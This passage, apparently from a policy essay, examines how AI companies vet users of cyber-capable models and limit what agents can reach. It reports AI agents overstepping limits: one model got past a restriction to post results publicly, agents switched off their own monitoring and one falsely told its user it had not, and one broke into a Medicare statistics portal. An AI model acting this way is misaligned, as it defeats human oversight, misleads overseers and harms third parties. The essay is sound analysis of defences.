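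| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

A person with Blue approval gets extra help from GPT-6 Sol but not from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The proof of identity that OpenAI accepts for one model is therefore not enough for the other, even for the same request.

Individuals must show a government ID and protect the account with a physical security key, which makes a verified account harder to steal, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations may have to describe their security work, and an administrator then turns on the extra access for particular employees or projects. Everyone must use the access only on systems they own or have permission to test.

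An ID check identifies the person OpenAI can hold responsible, but it doesn't prove that a particular computer belongs to that person. The company therefore also wants to see how people use the model. In April it warned that it might restrict customers who don't let it retain their data, or who reach the model through another company's platform, because it would know less about who was using the model and why.

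### What the agent can reach

Checking users does not protect against an honest user's agent going wrong. The people who deploy an agent can also limit the accounts and data it can access and the actions it can take. Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), recommends isolating agents, strictly controlling how they interact with other systems, and giving them more autonomy only as confidence in them grows.

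The maintainer could put the agent on a computer with no outside connection and give it a copy of the library. The agent could then find the memory bug, write an exploit and test it without touching anyone else's machine. It could also write the patch, but couldn't publish it without the password for the public library. As in ExxonMobil's framework, the agent has less permission but the same capability, and here the missing password enforces the limit.

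Isolation helps much less against the stranger, who can run the finished exploit elsewhere. If the agent runs on the AI company's computers, the company could at least block it from connecting to any machine whose owner hasn't agreed to the test. The company could perhaps confirm agreement by asking the owner to place a code on the machine.

| Rule | Information it needs | The maintainer's patch | The stranger's break-in |
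|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with exemptions | What the request asks for, and whether the account is exempt | May stop at the exploit unless the maintainer has an exemption | Blocked, unless the stranger disguises the request or uses an exempt account |
| Restricted release | Who the applicant is, what they defend and how well they protect their access | Gets the strong model only if the maintainer's organisation qualifies | No access, unless the stranger works for an admitted organisation or finds a similar model elsewhere |
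| Limits on reach | Which machines and accounts the agent can use, and who owns them | Goes ahead on an isolated copy | The agent can't attack the machine, but the stranger may take the exploit there |

Using the filter, the admission test and the limit on reach together should stop more strangers than using any one alone. If each independently stopped nine strangers in ten, only one in 1,000 would get past all three. But they can fail together, for example when a stranger with a stolen account from an admitted organisation gets past both the filter and the admission test. Only the limit on reach would then remain, and the stranger would have a one in ten chance of getting past it.

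### When the limit is only an instruction

Telling an agent what not to do is easier than taking away its access. OpenAI's disclosures from 2026 show how such instructions can fail, even when the user means no harm.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. During a test, it found a better way to train a small language model for a public contest. It had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which called for a public submission, and got past a technical restriction to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

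OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training could improve this. It also paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. Since a technical barrier failed in the contest case too, limits on what a model can reach also need to be tested against that model.

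Forgetting doesn't seem to explain two later cases. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had earlier received an instruction not to send messages while searching Slack, and treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new setup removed its connection to the monitoring system to match an example, then falsely told the user it hadn't.

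Both agents had considered whether to preserve the monitoring, and both took routine instructions as permission to weaken it. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. Clearer instructions might prevent these particular mistakes in future, but a company can guard against a wider range of mistakes by giving agents no power to change the monitoring.

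Giving an agent a harmless task does not confine it to that task. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese likewise said that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

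A limit on the agent's function would have allowed this task, and vetting would have approved the user, OpenAI itself. Even a list of permitted websites might have included the portal, because anyone studying medical spending would want its published figures. A limit on actions, such as letting the agent read published pages and do nothing else there, would have come closer to preventing the breach.

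### Who gets left out, and who decides

Vetting favours large organisations, which have security departments and staff to fill in the forms. Eight of the 17 participants named in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) were banks or investment firms. A volunteer who maintains a software library alone can't apply for Daybreak Red. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and developers to need the most advanced tools, but by June it had admitted only about 200 organisations to Glasswing, or about one in 1,000 even if just 200,000 need them.

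The companies have responded with funding and wider programmes. OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits for security work, with small specialist firms among the first recipients, and Anthropic has promised $35 million in credits for open-source security. Admitting a few organisations can also protect many people, because everyone who installs a patched library benefits. This argument holds for popular software, but not for a hospital's old booking program that nobody else uses.

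OpenAI also says it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promises objective criteria. But according to its help page, support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The promise is less reassuring when applicants can't find out which criterion they failed. After finding a technical fault in the process, OpenAI removed some people's access and made them apply again.

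Users of open-weight models can't be vetted, because anyone can download the models without an account. OpenAI said in February that open-weight models with strong hacking skills would soon be available. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The usual reply is that restricted release gives defenders a head start, but how much this helps depends on how fast they can repair software. Anthropic now sees checking, reporting and patching flaws as the bottleneck. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Once attackers have similar models, an owner who takes a month to install a patch could be exposed for nearly all of that time. Companies that use open models honestly can still limit what an agent can reach, since they can withhold passwords from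 a downloaded model as easily as from a hosted one.

Restricted access also concentrates power. A few American companies choose which foreign banks and electricity suppliers may use their strongest models, and the US government can overrule them. The American export order of 12 June overruled them ten days after Anthropic announced partners in more than 15 countries. Australian experts in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* call for better control of, and access to, Australia's own AI.

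An open release would also give that power to intruders. This is a strong reason for some restriction, but it doesn't show that the developer should choose the users. OpenAI has let American and British government bodies test GPT-5.4-Cyber, but it hasn't given them a say in who else may have access. An independent body that heard appeals from rejected applicants would answer more of the objection. Power inside the companies needs limits too, because employees may have less restricted tools than the public. For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends controls on insiders "up to and including the company's CEO".

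### Regulating the company

Another proposal is to regulate the developer instead of each model or use. A regulator could then examine how a company trains, tests and guards its models, including those it never sells. Anthropic thinks its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if outside bodies oversaw all the relevant frontier developers. Those bodies would decide which companies must analyse their risks and whether their arguments for safety are good enough. One analysis could cover a broad category of models, and the bodies could spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

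The Medicare breach is a good argument for this approach. A rule that applied only when a company released a model wouldn't have covered an internal agent, but a rule for the company could have required it to isolate such agents and report accidents quickly. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened. It told the Australian agency responsible for Medicare 29 days later, by emailing an address for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message until the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. If OpenAI had been required to notify victims within, say, three days of discovery, Australia would have learned of the breach in mid-August.

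Regulating companies still requires deciding which ones to regulate. A threshold based on spending or computing power could miss a small firm that modifies a downloaded model, and a large developer might move risky work to a contractor. The overseer would also depend on the company's own records. A mistake in an analysis that covered many models would affect them all. An overseer could check that OpenAI had a sound procedure for trusted access, but OpenAI would still have to decide whether to help each user, such as the person who claims to maintain the library.
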